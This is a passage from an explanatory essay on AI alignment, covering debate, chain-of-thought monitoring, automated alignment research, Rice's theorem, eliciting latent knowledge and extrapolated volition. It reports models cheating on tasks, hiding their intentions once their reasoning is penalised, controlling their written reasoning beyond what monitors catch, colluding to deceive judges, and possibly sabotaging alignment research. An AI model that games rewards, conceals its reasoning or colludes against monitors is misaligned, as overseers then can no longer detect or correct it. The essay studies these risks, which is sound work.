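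The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent. If the first model passes a subtle fault to the second, all the later guards may fail to detect it. Burns and colleagues tried a similar approach, training models of increasing size in turn. It helped with chess puzzles, hardly helped with language tasks, and didn't help with predicting human preferences.

Even a high success rate may not be enough if people have to keep repeating the process. If the chance of permanently losing control were 10% each year, the chance of still being in control would fall to 50% after about six and a half years.

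The games were simple, and the models played the part of an untrustworthy AI only because the researchers told them to. The debates also relied on the debaters really opposing each other. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced AIs might cooperate to deceive the judge, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents showed that AIs may cooperate even when they are supposed to work alone.

### Reading the model's reasoning

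A judge who can't assess a model's answer may still learn something from how the model reached it. Similarly, a teacher who can't solve a problem can tell that something is wrong if a student's working includes "copy this from the back of the book". In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had one model read another's chain of thought for signs of cheating. This could be far more effective than watching only what the model did, and the monitor could be weaker than the model it watched.

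Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, gives two reasons why monitoring a model's written reasoning works. The design of current language models forces them to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks, much as most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers. Models are also bad at keeping information out of their reasoning, even when told to. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from rival companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, recommends more research on the method but warns that some misbehaviour goes unnoticed.

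By September 2026, Pachocki reported that OpenAI could rely on this kind of monitoring less and less. He gave three reasons:

- **Models mix reasoning with communication.** They now talk to people, use tools and exchange messages with other AIs while they work. Developers have to supervise many of these messages, so it is harder to leave the reasoning itself ungraded.
- **Models are getting better at controlling their reasoning.** They can increasingly think about what they write in their chain of thought and change it.
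- **Models can do more without written reasoning.** Better pretraining lets them solve harder problems directly, leaving nothing for a monitor to read.

People may also notice such changes late. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could control its chain of thought better than any other current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test that revealed it did not yet exist.

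Pachocki thinks these problems may be solvable. He hopes to combine reading a model's written reasoning with monitors that directly access the activity inside its network. Still, he expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress.

### A penalty for admitting it

When a monitor finds a model planning to cheat, developers can penalise the plan. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that this didn't stop most of the misbehaviour and taught the models to hide their intentions. A model can avoid the penalty by no longer revealing its plans, even if it still cheats.

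Google later made this mistake accidentally. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty meant for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. No released model came from the run. Cheng quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less common in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of its cheats that the model did not disclose rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

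To see what a monitor would make of this, suppose the 26% rise means that 1,000 cheats became 1,260.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheats the model mentions** | 888 | 801 |
| **Cheats it doesn't mention** | 112 | 459 |
| **All cheats** | 1,000 | 1,260 |

Cheating rose by a quarter, but counting only the cheats that the model mentioned would suggest a fall of about a tenth. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheats about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably made the model mention its cheats less often, though the evidence comes from only one small run and its comparison.

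Anthropic, like Google, has made this kind of mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that such accidents give people a misleading picture of how well aligned current models are. A model's deliberate misbehavior might look like an innocent mistake. If developers then use its reasoning to train newer models, those models may learn to disguise their thinking too. Redwood notes that Anthropic doesn't rely much on written reasoning when it argues that its models are safe, so the accidents weaken that argument less than they might.

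### Asking AI to solve alignment

If people can't find good enough methods in time, perhaps AI can. Pachocki wants OpenAI to build an automated AI researcher and use it to work on alignment, while finding ways for people to stay involved. He argues that alignment has usually advanced alongside AI in general. For example, developers could monitor a model's chain of thought only once models reasoned in writing. Another argument for the plan is that if AI speeds up every other kind of AI research, alignment research done by hand will fall behind.

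One objection is that people would be relying on AI they don't know how to check. A misaligned AI might deliberately produce bad alignment research. Even an AI with no bad intentions might produce work that looks good but is wrong, if its training rewarded it for convincing its judges. Such a mistake could go unnoticed for a long time, because the final test of a method for controlling superintelligent AI comes when somebody builds that AI.

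Defenders of the plan can answer that people can check some of this research themselves, for example by running a mathematical proof through a proof checker or repeating an experiment. If an AI invents a tool for detecting hidden goals, researchers can train a model to have a hidden goal and see whether the tool finds it. It is much harder to check whether a method that works on today's models will also work on more capable ones.

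The amount of work an AI can produce is another difficulty. Suppose it produces 1,000 results, of which five contain a dangerous error. Reviewers have time to read 100 of them, chosen at random, and recognise half the errors in what they read. Each dangerous error then has a 5% chance of being found, and the reviewers have about a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of missing all five. If they read all 1,000 results, that chance falls to about 3% (0.5⁵). But this assumes that the chances of recognising each error are independent. If all five errors depend on one idea that none of the reviewers understands, the reviewers could read everything and still miss them all.

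*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no literature on how to extend human checking to the large volumes of code and experiments that automated research would produce. Some researchers are developing **AI control**, safeguards designed to work even if a model is trying to get around them. Similarly, a bank may require two signatures for a large payment whether or not it suspects anyone. These safeguards can make individual tasks safer, but they don't show when automated research as a whole has become too risky for a company to continue.

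This circularity doesn't necessarily make checking impossible. When telescopes were new, people could point one at a distant building, then walk over and confirm what they had seen, which gave them some reason to trust the telescope when they pointed it at Jupiter. Researchers can similarly test an AI on questions they can already answer before relying on it for others. But a telescope works the same way wherever it points, whereas an AI may be able to tell which of its answers people can check.

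Pachocki doesn't want to rely on the plan alone. He believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. His plan therefore depends on companies being willing to stop when they can't verify their AI's work, even if the work looks excellent and a competitor keeps going.

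### Why no program can check every program

Nobody can write a program that determines, for every AI, whether it is harmful, though having one would make checking AIs much simpler. In 1936 Turing proved that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice extended this result to almost every question about what programs do.

The proof is short. Suppose someone sells a perfect checker that can read any program and always correctly answers "harmful" or "harmless". A customer then writes a program called Contrary, which does the following:

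1. It runs the checker on a copy of its own code.
2. If the checker's answer is "harmful", Contrary stops and does nothing.
3. If the answer is "harmless", Contrary deletes every file on the computer.

Contrary does nothing if the checker labels it harmful and deletes the files if the checker labels it harmless, so the checker is wrong either way. A perfect checker therefore can't exist. Neither more computing power nor a superintelligence would help, because the argument applies to any checker that is a program.

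The theorem only rules out a method that gives the right answer for every possible program. It doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe, so it doesn't show that safe superintelligence is mathematically impossible, although some people conclude that it does. Turing's result about stopping works the same way. No procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will stop, yet anyone can see that a program that counts to ten and then ends will stop.

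A checker could also answer "I can't tell" and still be useful. Contrary would then be no problem for it, and developers could refuse to run any program it didn't approve. They might have to reject many harmless programs, but they can write programs that are easier to check.

Sometimes people can even limit a program they don't understand. Suppose a complicated AI sets the insulin doses a pump delivers, and a simple device caps each dose at a fixed maximum. People can prove, without understanding the AI, that no patient will receive more than the maximum in one dose if the device works.

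But the device can't guarantee that the patient will be safe, because a dose below the maximum may still be wrong. A machine can check a dose against the maximum because both are numbers, but nobody has written a formula for harm in general. Whether a piece of advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next. To prove that an AI is safe, people would need an exact definition of "safe" and an AI whose behaviour was simple or restricted enough for them to prove that it met the definition.

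## What would human values mean to a mind with concepts we lack?

People can define "safe" only with the concepts they have at the time. Even if they find a definition that satisfies them, and the machine's goal is exactly what they asked for, the machine may discover that their request rested on false assumptions about the world.

Doctors have faced a small version of this problem. For most of history, people whose brains stopped working soon lost their heartbeat too, so nobody had to decide which counted as death. Then ventilators kept hearts beating in patients whose brains had permanently stopped. A doctor who had promised to treat someone "until death" could know everything about the patient's condition and still not know whether the promise had ended.

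### Four squares or five

When an agent replaces its ontology, its model of what the world contains, its goal may still refer to things in the old one. De Blanc (2011) called this an **ontological crisis** in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. In his example, an agent that has learned classical physics has to keep part of a room at a certain temperature, a goal that depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all.

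The agent could avoid the crisis if its goal referred only to its own inputs, such as a thermometer reading, which don't depend on what it believes about physics. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people care about the room's temperature rather than the reading, and an agent that cares only about the reading may tamper with the thermometer.

He proposed translating the goal instead. For each state in the new model, the agent works out how likely it is to correspond to each state in the old one. It then averages the old values:

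value of a new state = Σ P(old state, given the new state) × value of the old state

A computer searches for two translations between the agent's old and new models, one in each direction, that let either model stand in for the other. The agent can translate a state from the new model into the old one, predict there what an action will do, and translate the result back. The translations are better the closer this result is to the new model's own prediction. The two models should also predict the same observations for the agent.

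De Blanc tried this on an agent whose model of the world is a corridor of four squares and whose goal is to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. The table gives the best translation from ten runs of the search, with the probabilities rounded. The last column shows an invented case in which the programmer chose the third square as the goal.

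| New square | Matching old square | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | 2 or 3, equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| **4** | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **5** | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With de Blanc's goal, the agent still goes to the right end, as most people would expect. With the invented goal, it goes to the fourth square, because that square is one step from the right end, as the old third square was. This is correct if the programmer wanted the agent next to the last square, but wrong if the agent was meant to stand under a lamp three squares from the left wall. The old model didn't record the reason for the goal, so no translation between the models can recover it.

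The translation is imperfect even in this tiny world. A step right from the new middle square always leads to the fourth square, but translating through the old model gives that result a probability of only 36%. De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said it would not be practical for large models. He hoped it would start a discussion.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) suggested describing goals so that they would pick out the right objects in whatever model the agent learned. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) added that the agent should recalculate its goal as its model improves, but noted that the agent might try to stop these updates to protect its current goal.

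De Blanc's agent at least has an explicit list of values to translate. A language model instead learns what "honest" or "consent" means from human examples. When a case is unlike any of them, the model has to extend the word somehow, and there is no visible translation for people to check.

### What is true and what people would believe

People could catch many bad translations if the AI honestly told them what its plans would lead to. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why it is hard to train an AI to do this. The AI's knowledge is "latent", or hidden, because it concerns things that the people asking can't observe.

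"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of complicated machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, computes what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. People watch the predicted video and approve a plan if the diamond is on its pedestal at the end. But the video would look the same if someone had replaced the diamond with a fake or tampered with the camera. To predict such a video correctly, the predictor must in some sense take the trick into account.

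Developers could therefore add a reporter, a part that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They would train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well on these cases. The **direct translator** puts the predictor's conclusions into human terms. The **human simulator** works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

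| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody touches the diamond** | A diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| **A thief openly carries it off** | An empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| **A thief swaps it for a perfect fake** | A diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

Training can include the first two cases but not the third, because the people who label the examples would label it incorrectly. Their mistakes can even lead training to favor the human simulator. If three of 10,000 labels are wrong, the direct translator matches 9,997 of them, while the human simulator matches all 10,000.

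Christiano and colleagues looked for solutions by having an imaginary "builder" propose a training method and a "breaker" look for a case in which it fails. The builder might have one person secretly operate the vault and label the results, since that person knows about tricks an observer would miss. But the reporter could simulate a more careful observer who checks for every trick a person could think of. That observer would still miss a trick that relied on a fact about transistors no human knows.

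The builder might also favour simpler reporters. A human simulator needs a whole model of how people think, while a translator needs only a kind of dictionary. The breaker replies that the dictionary gets longer as the AI's concepts get further from ours. The entry for "person" is short if the AI thinks in terms of solid objects, longer if it thinks in molecules, and longer still if it thinks in fields. At some point it becomes simpler to simulate a human than to translate for one. If so, training would favour a reporter that tells people what they already believe once the AI's concepts had become very unlike theirs.

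The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe another attempt, which rewards reporters whose answers are hard to predict from outside. A human simulator could pass by using the predictor's internal state to pick at random among the stories that fit the video.

In June 2026, Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that part of the difficulty is unavoidable. If the people or programs judging an AI's answers make mistakes that the AI can learn to predict, any sufficiently capable AI that maximises its score will learn to simulate the judge. Even if the judges make no mistakes during training, feedback on behaviour alone can't guarantee an honest AI if they would make mistakes elsewhere. This second result shows only that training may go wrong. It also applies only to methods that don't favour one AI over another when both perform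 equally well, so it doesn't rule out methods that look inside the network.

*MechELK* (2026) proposes one such method, and its tests include models trained to answer incorrectly while still knowing the correct answer. There is also some encouraging evidence about ordinary questions. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred models' beliefs from many responses, then asked the models directly for a single probability. For the best models, that answer had over 90% of the predictive power of the inferred belief. This shows that capable models are consistent, but a model that always said what a well-informed human would believe could be consistent too.

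Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables. They admit that without this assumption it is hard even to say what an honest answer is. Christiano and colleagues discuss a case in which an AI knows about viruses but people think that miasma, or bad air, causes flu. People can use the word "miasma" to refer to something real even though they are wrong about the cause. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the AI can reasonably say that miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern people use that word for. If someone poisoned the guests, the AI should say there was no miasma, even though they look just as ill.

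Some concepts refer to things that don't exist. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer mentions the problem of an AI that serves people who care what happens to ghosts. The AI can tell them that ghosts don't exist, but it can't translate their wish into one about something else without deciding what they should have wanted.

### What we would want if we knew more

That decision depends on which people the AI asks and how much they have learned by then. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should work out what people would want if they understood the situation. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so Fred's "volition" is box B even though his decision is box A.

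**Coherent extrapolated volition** applies this to all of humanity. The AI would work out what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would then act where those wishes agree. A strong, settled wish held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%.

Yudkowsky did not want programmers to set the values of the future by writing them down. Their list would leave out much that people care about and preserve their mistakes. Slavery once seemed normal to many people, and something we do today may look just as bad to our descendants. He asked himself what he would advise terrorists who were programming a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to do good. He would tell them not to trust their present convictions, so he thought he should follow the same advice.

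He named three things that make a volition hard to work out:

- **Spread** means that it could turn out in several ways. Fred might want a banana tomorrow, or he might not.
- **Muddle** means that it contradicts itself. Fred will complain if he gets a banana and complain if he doesn't.
- **Distance** means that it would be hard to explain to the person as they are now.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thought this was a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have. In his view, an AI should need much less certainty to follow our distant selves' prohibitions than to follow their requests. He soon decided that such rules might not belong in the starting procedure, which was mainly meant to find out what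 procedure people would want in its place.

### Would we agree, and would we accept the answer?

People may not come to want the same things, however much they learn. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief of his tribe with a computer scientist who wants to solve a puzzle about patterns on a grid. More knowledge would change what both of them want, but there is no obvious reason their wishes should converge. Even one person's values might depend on the order in which they read the same books.

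Yudkowsky accepted that different starting procedures could lead to different results, each the best by its own standards. He didn't mind, as long as each was a nice place to live. But judging that requires a standard of niceness, and choosing one was the problem the procedure was meant to solve. *On the limits of idealized values* lists circularity among the main difficulties for any theory that bases what we should value on what an ideal version of us would value. Another is passivity, since hypothetical selves can't choose for us unless we ourselves decide to let them.

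A more basic objection is that humanity may not have a shared wish that could be discovered. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) argues that people have the rich, particular morality of their own culture rather than a hidden common goal.

People who never agree can still make deals. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) think partial agreement combined with trade is a more plausible route to a good future than full agreement. For example, one group might care most about wild nature on Earth and another about creating as many happy lives as possible. If the first group got Earth and the second got the other planets, both would have nearly everything they wanted. The danger is extortion, where a third group threatens to create something the others hate unless they meet its demands.

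Even if everyone's improved wishes agreed, they might horrify us. Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. Given a veto over the future, they would have blocked some of its best parts.

Yudkowsky therefore asked whether people in the present should be able to veto the future at all. He considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But a wiser future and a ruined one might both shock the judge. A veto may let our prejudices win, but without one, nobody will catch a mistake in the procedure. He left the question open.

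### Humans who serve ants

Conitzer asks whether people could give a superintelligence sensible instructions even if it were certain to follow them. It would have options that no human has imagined, so he illustrates the problem with ants that have somehow aligned humans with ant interests. In seven short memoirs, the humans describe how they serve the ants.

| | How the humans serve the ants | What happens |
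|---|---|---|
| **1** | They build bridges and spear anteaters, but never study the world | A disease destroys colonies, and the humans have no idea what it is |
| **2** | They pursue the satisfaction of killing anteaters near colonies | They breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the ants in order to kill them |
| **3** | They study in their free time but act only in the old ways | They identify a deadly fungus and go on as before |
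| **4** | They may only give the ants information | They can point out food but can't explain infection |
| **5** | They may use their science, but only for actions the ants would recognise | They lead infected ants away but may not make a medicine |
| **6** | They may do anything that leaves the ant hill unchanged | They fill the galaxy with defences for ants who can never leave Earth |
| **7** | They do what the ants would want if they understood | A council sends some ants travelling at almost the speed of light |

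The anteater farms are worse than the usual example of a paper clip maximiser, because people can see in advance why the maximiser is dangerous. Ants have no concept of a farm, so they couldn't have forbidden the farms or understood afterwards what had gone wrong.

Stricter limits prevent this kind of disaster but also rule out the cure. Ants can't conceive of either the farm or the medicine, so a rule against actions that ants can't understand forbids both. An AI that may only answer questions would have the same limitation, because it might know how to prevent a catastrophe but have no way to make people understand the solution.

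The council in the last memoir is trying to work out the ants' extrapolated volition. It puts ants on fast spaceships, where time passes more slowly for them, so that they can watch other colonies develop at high speed. Its members disagree about whether ants would want this. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because an ant that could understand it would no longer be much like an ant. The council might instead give the ants as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, but that would be a human idea of what is good for ants.

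The ant analogy exaggerates our helplessness, because people can have wishes about things they don't understand. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of paper clips or solar systems, but he still wouldn't want anyone to turn the solar system into paper clips. Unlike ants, people can also ask an AI to explain as much as it can and to avoid irreversible changes that they haven't understood.

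Conitzer acknowledges that future AI may not be as far above us as we are above ants. With help and effort, people might still understand enough to take part in important decisions. He isn't confident of this, and points out that a century after physicists developed quantum theory, people still have little intuitive grasp of it. But grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's ideas from a few examples. So far the gap looks more like the one between a student and a very good teacher, though we can't infer much from that about how large it could become.

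### Keep our values, let them grow, or defer?

Suppose an AI invents a way for two friends to share their memories directly. One of them remembers a secret that a third person told her. We can't tell from our ideas of privacy whether she may share that memory, because until now she could keep a secret by not repeating it. The AI could apply our present values, help people work out new ones, or decide for itself.

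**Keeping present values fixed** protects people from being talked out of them. An AI that may revise our values can also revise the ones that restrain it. *Position* (2026) notes that an AI guided by extrapolated volition would deceive us if it concluded that wiser humans would approve of kind lies. The paper instead proposes fixed minimum standards of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness, with room for different values beyond them. Some people would go further and keep the future recognisably human, which *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* calls the "humanity forever" view. A world run by AI might violate no human moral principle and still contain nothing that people today care about.

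The main drawback of written values is that the words can stay the same while the world changes. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2025) gives the example of an AI that must obtain consent, which its developers take to mean that the user said yes. Later the AI becomes so close to its users that they say yes to things they would once have refused, and the rule provides no way to distinguish willing agreement from cultivated trust. The meaning of "transparency" can split in the same way, between explanations that are clear and explanations that are true. Spizzirri doesn't object to written values as such, but he thinks they become a trap when people stop revising them. He acknowledges that he hasn't proved every fixed specification must fail.

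**Letting values grow with human participation** spares the AI from having to know what is good in the distant future. Christiano and colleagues suggest a way to do this. A person can't judge the year 3000, but they can judge fairly well whether they would trust the person they might be tomorrow, after a day of eating, sleeping and talking with friends. That future self can choose whom to trust the day after, and so on, and each can learn a little more than the last. In the meantime, the AI has to keep people safe and preserve their power to decide. For example, a few volunteers could try sharing memories, and everyone else could see how it affected them before deciding on a rule.

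But small risks can accumulate. If each day brought a one in 10,000 chance of a serious mistake that nobody noticed, the chance of avoiding one for 30 years would be about one in three. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already run this risk whenever they make choices that shape who they will become.

Someone could also steer the process on purpose. In one of their examples, a brilliant marketer designs a ten-second advertisement that leads a man, five years later, to devote his life to paper clips without ever noticing anything wrong. As a defence, they propose that the AI consider the other advertisements he might equally well have seen. If only one of them leads him to love paper clips, the AI should distrust that result. This fails when the unusual case is the healthy one. If people slowly went mad in every atmosphere except our own, they would be mad in most of the futures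 the AI considered, and it would distrust the one where they stayed sane. The AI would therefore also need to favour conditions similar to those people are used to. The plan depends on honest answers about what is happening to people, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

**Deferring to the wiser mind** would free the future from our prejudices. If there are moral truths, a superintelligence may be better than we are at finding them, as Conitzer notes, and our record gives little reason to think we have found them all. A supporter could say the AI should decide about shared memories for the same reason a doctor, rather than a patient's great-grandfather, should choose the patient's medicine.

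The drawback is that people would have to accept the answer, whatever it was. Conitzer asks whether we would be willing to let humanity gradually die out if the right thing to do were to fill the universe with a certain kind of lizard. If there are no moral truths, the AI might be guided only by whatever its training instilled. People would also have to know that the AI was wise rather than merely persuasive, and its record of moral judgements would be harder to check than a doctor's record of cures.

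One advantage of growth over both alternatives is that it can still lead to either. People who learn more may decide to make some rules permanent, and the procedure Christiano and colleagues describe lets them hand a decision to a machine. But values that nobody may revise can't grow later, and people who have given up control may be unable to take it back. The disadvantage of growth is that it takes time. Volunteers might need years to learn how sharing memories affects a friendship, and a country that lets its AI decide won't have to wait for them.
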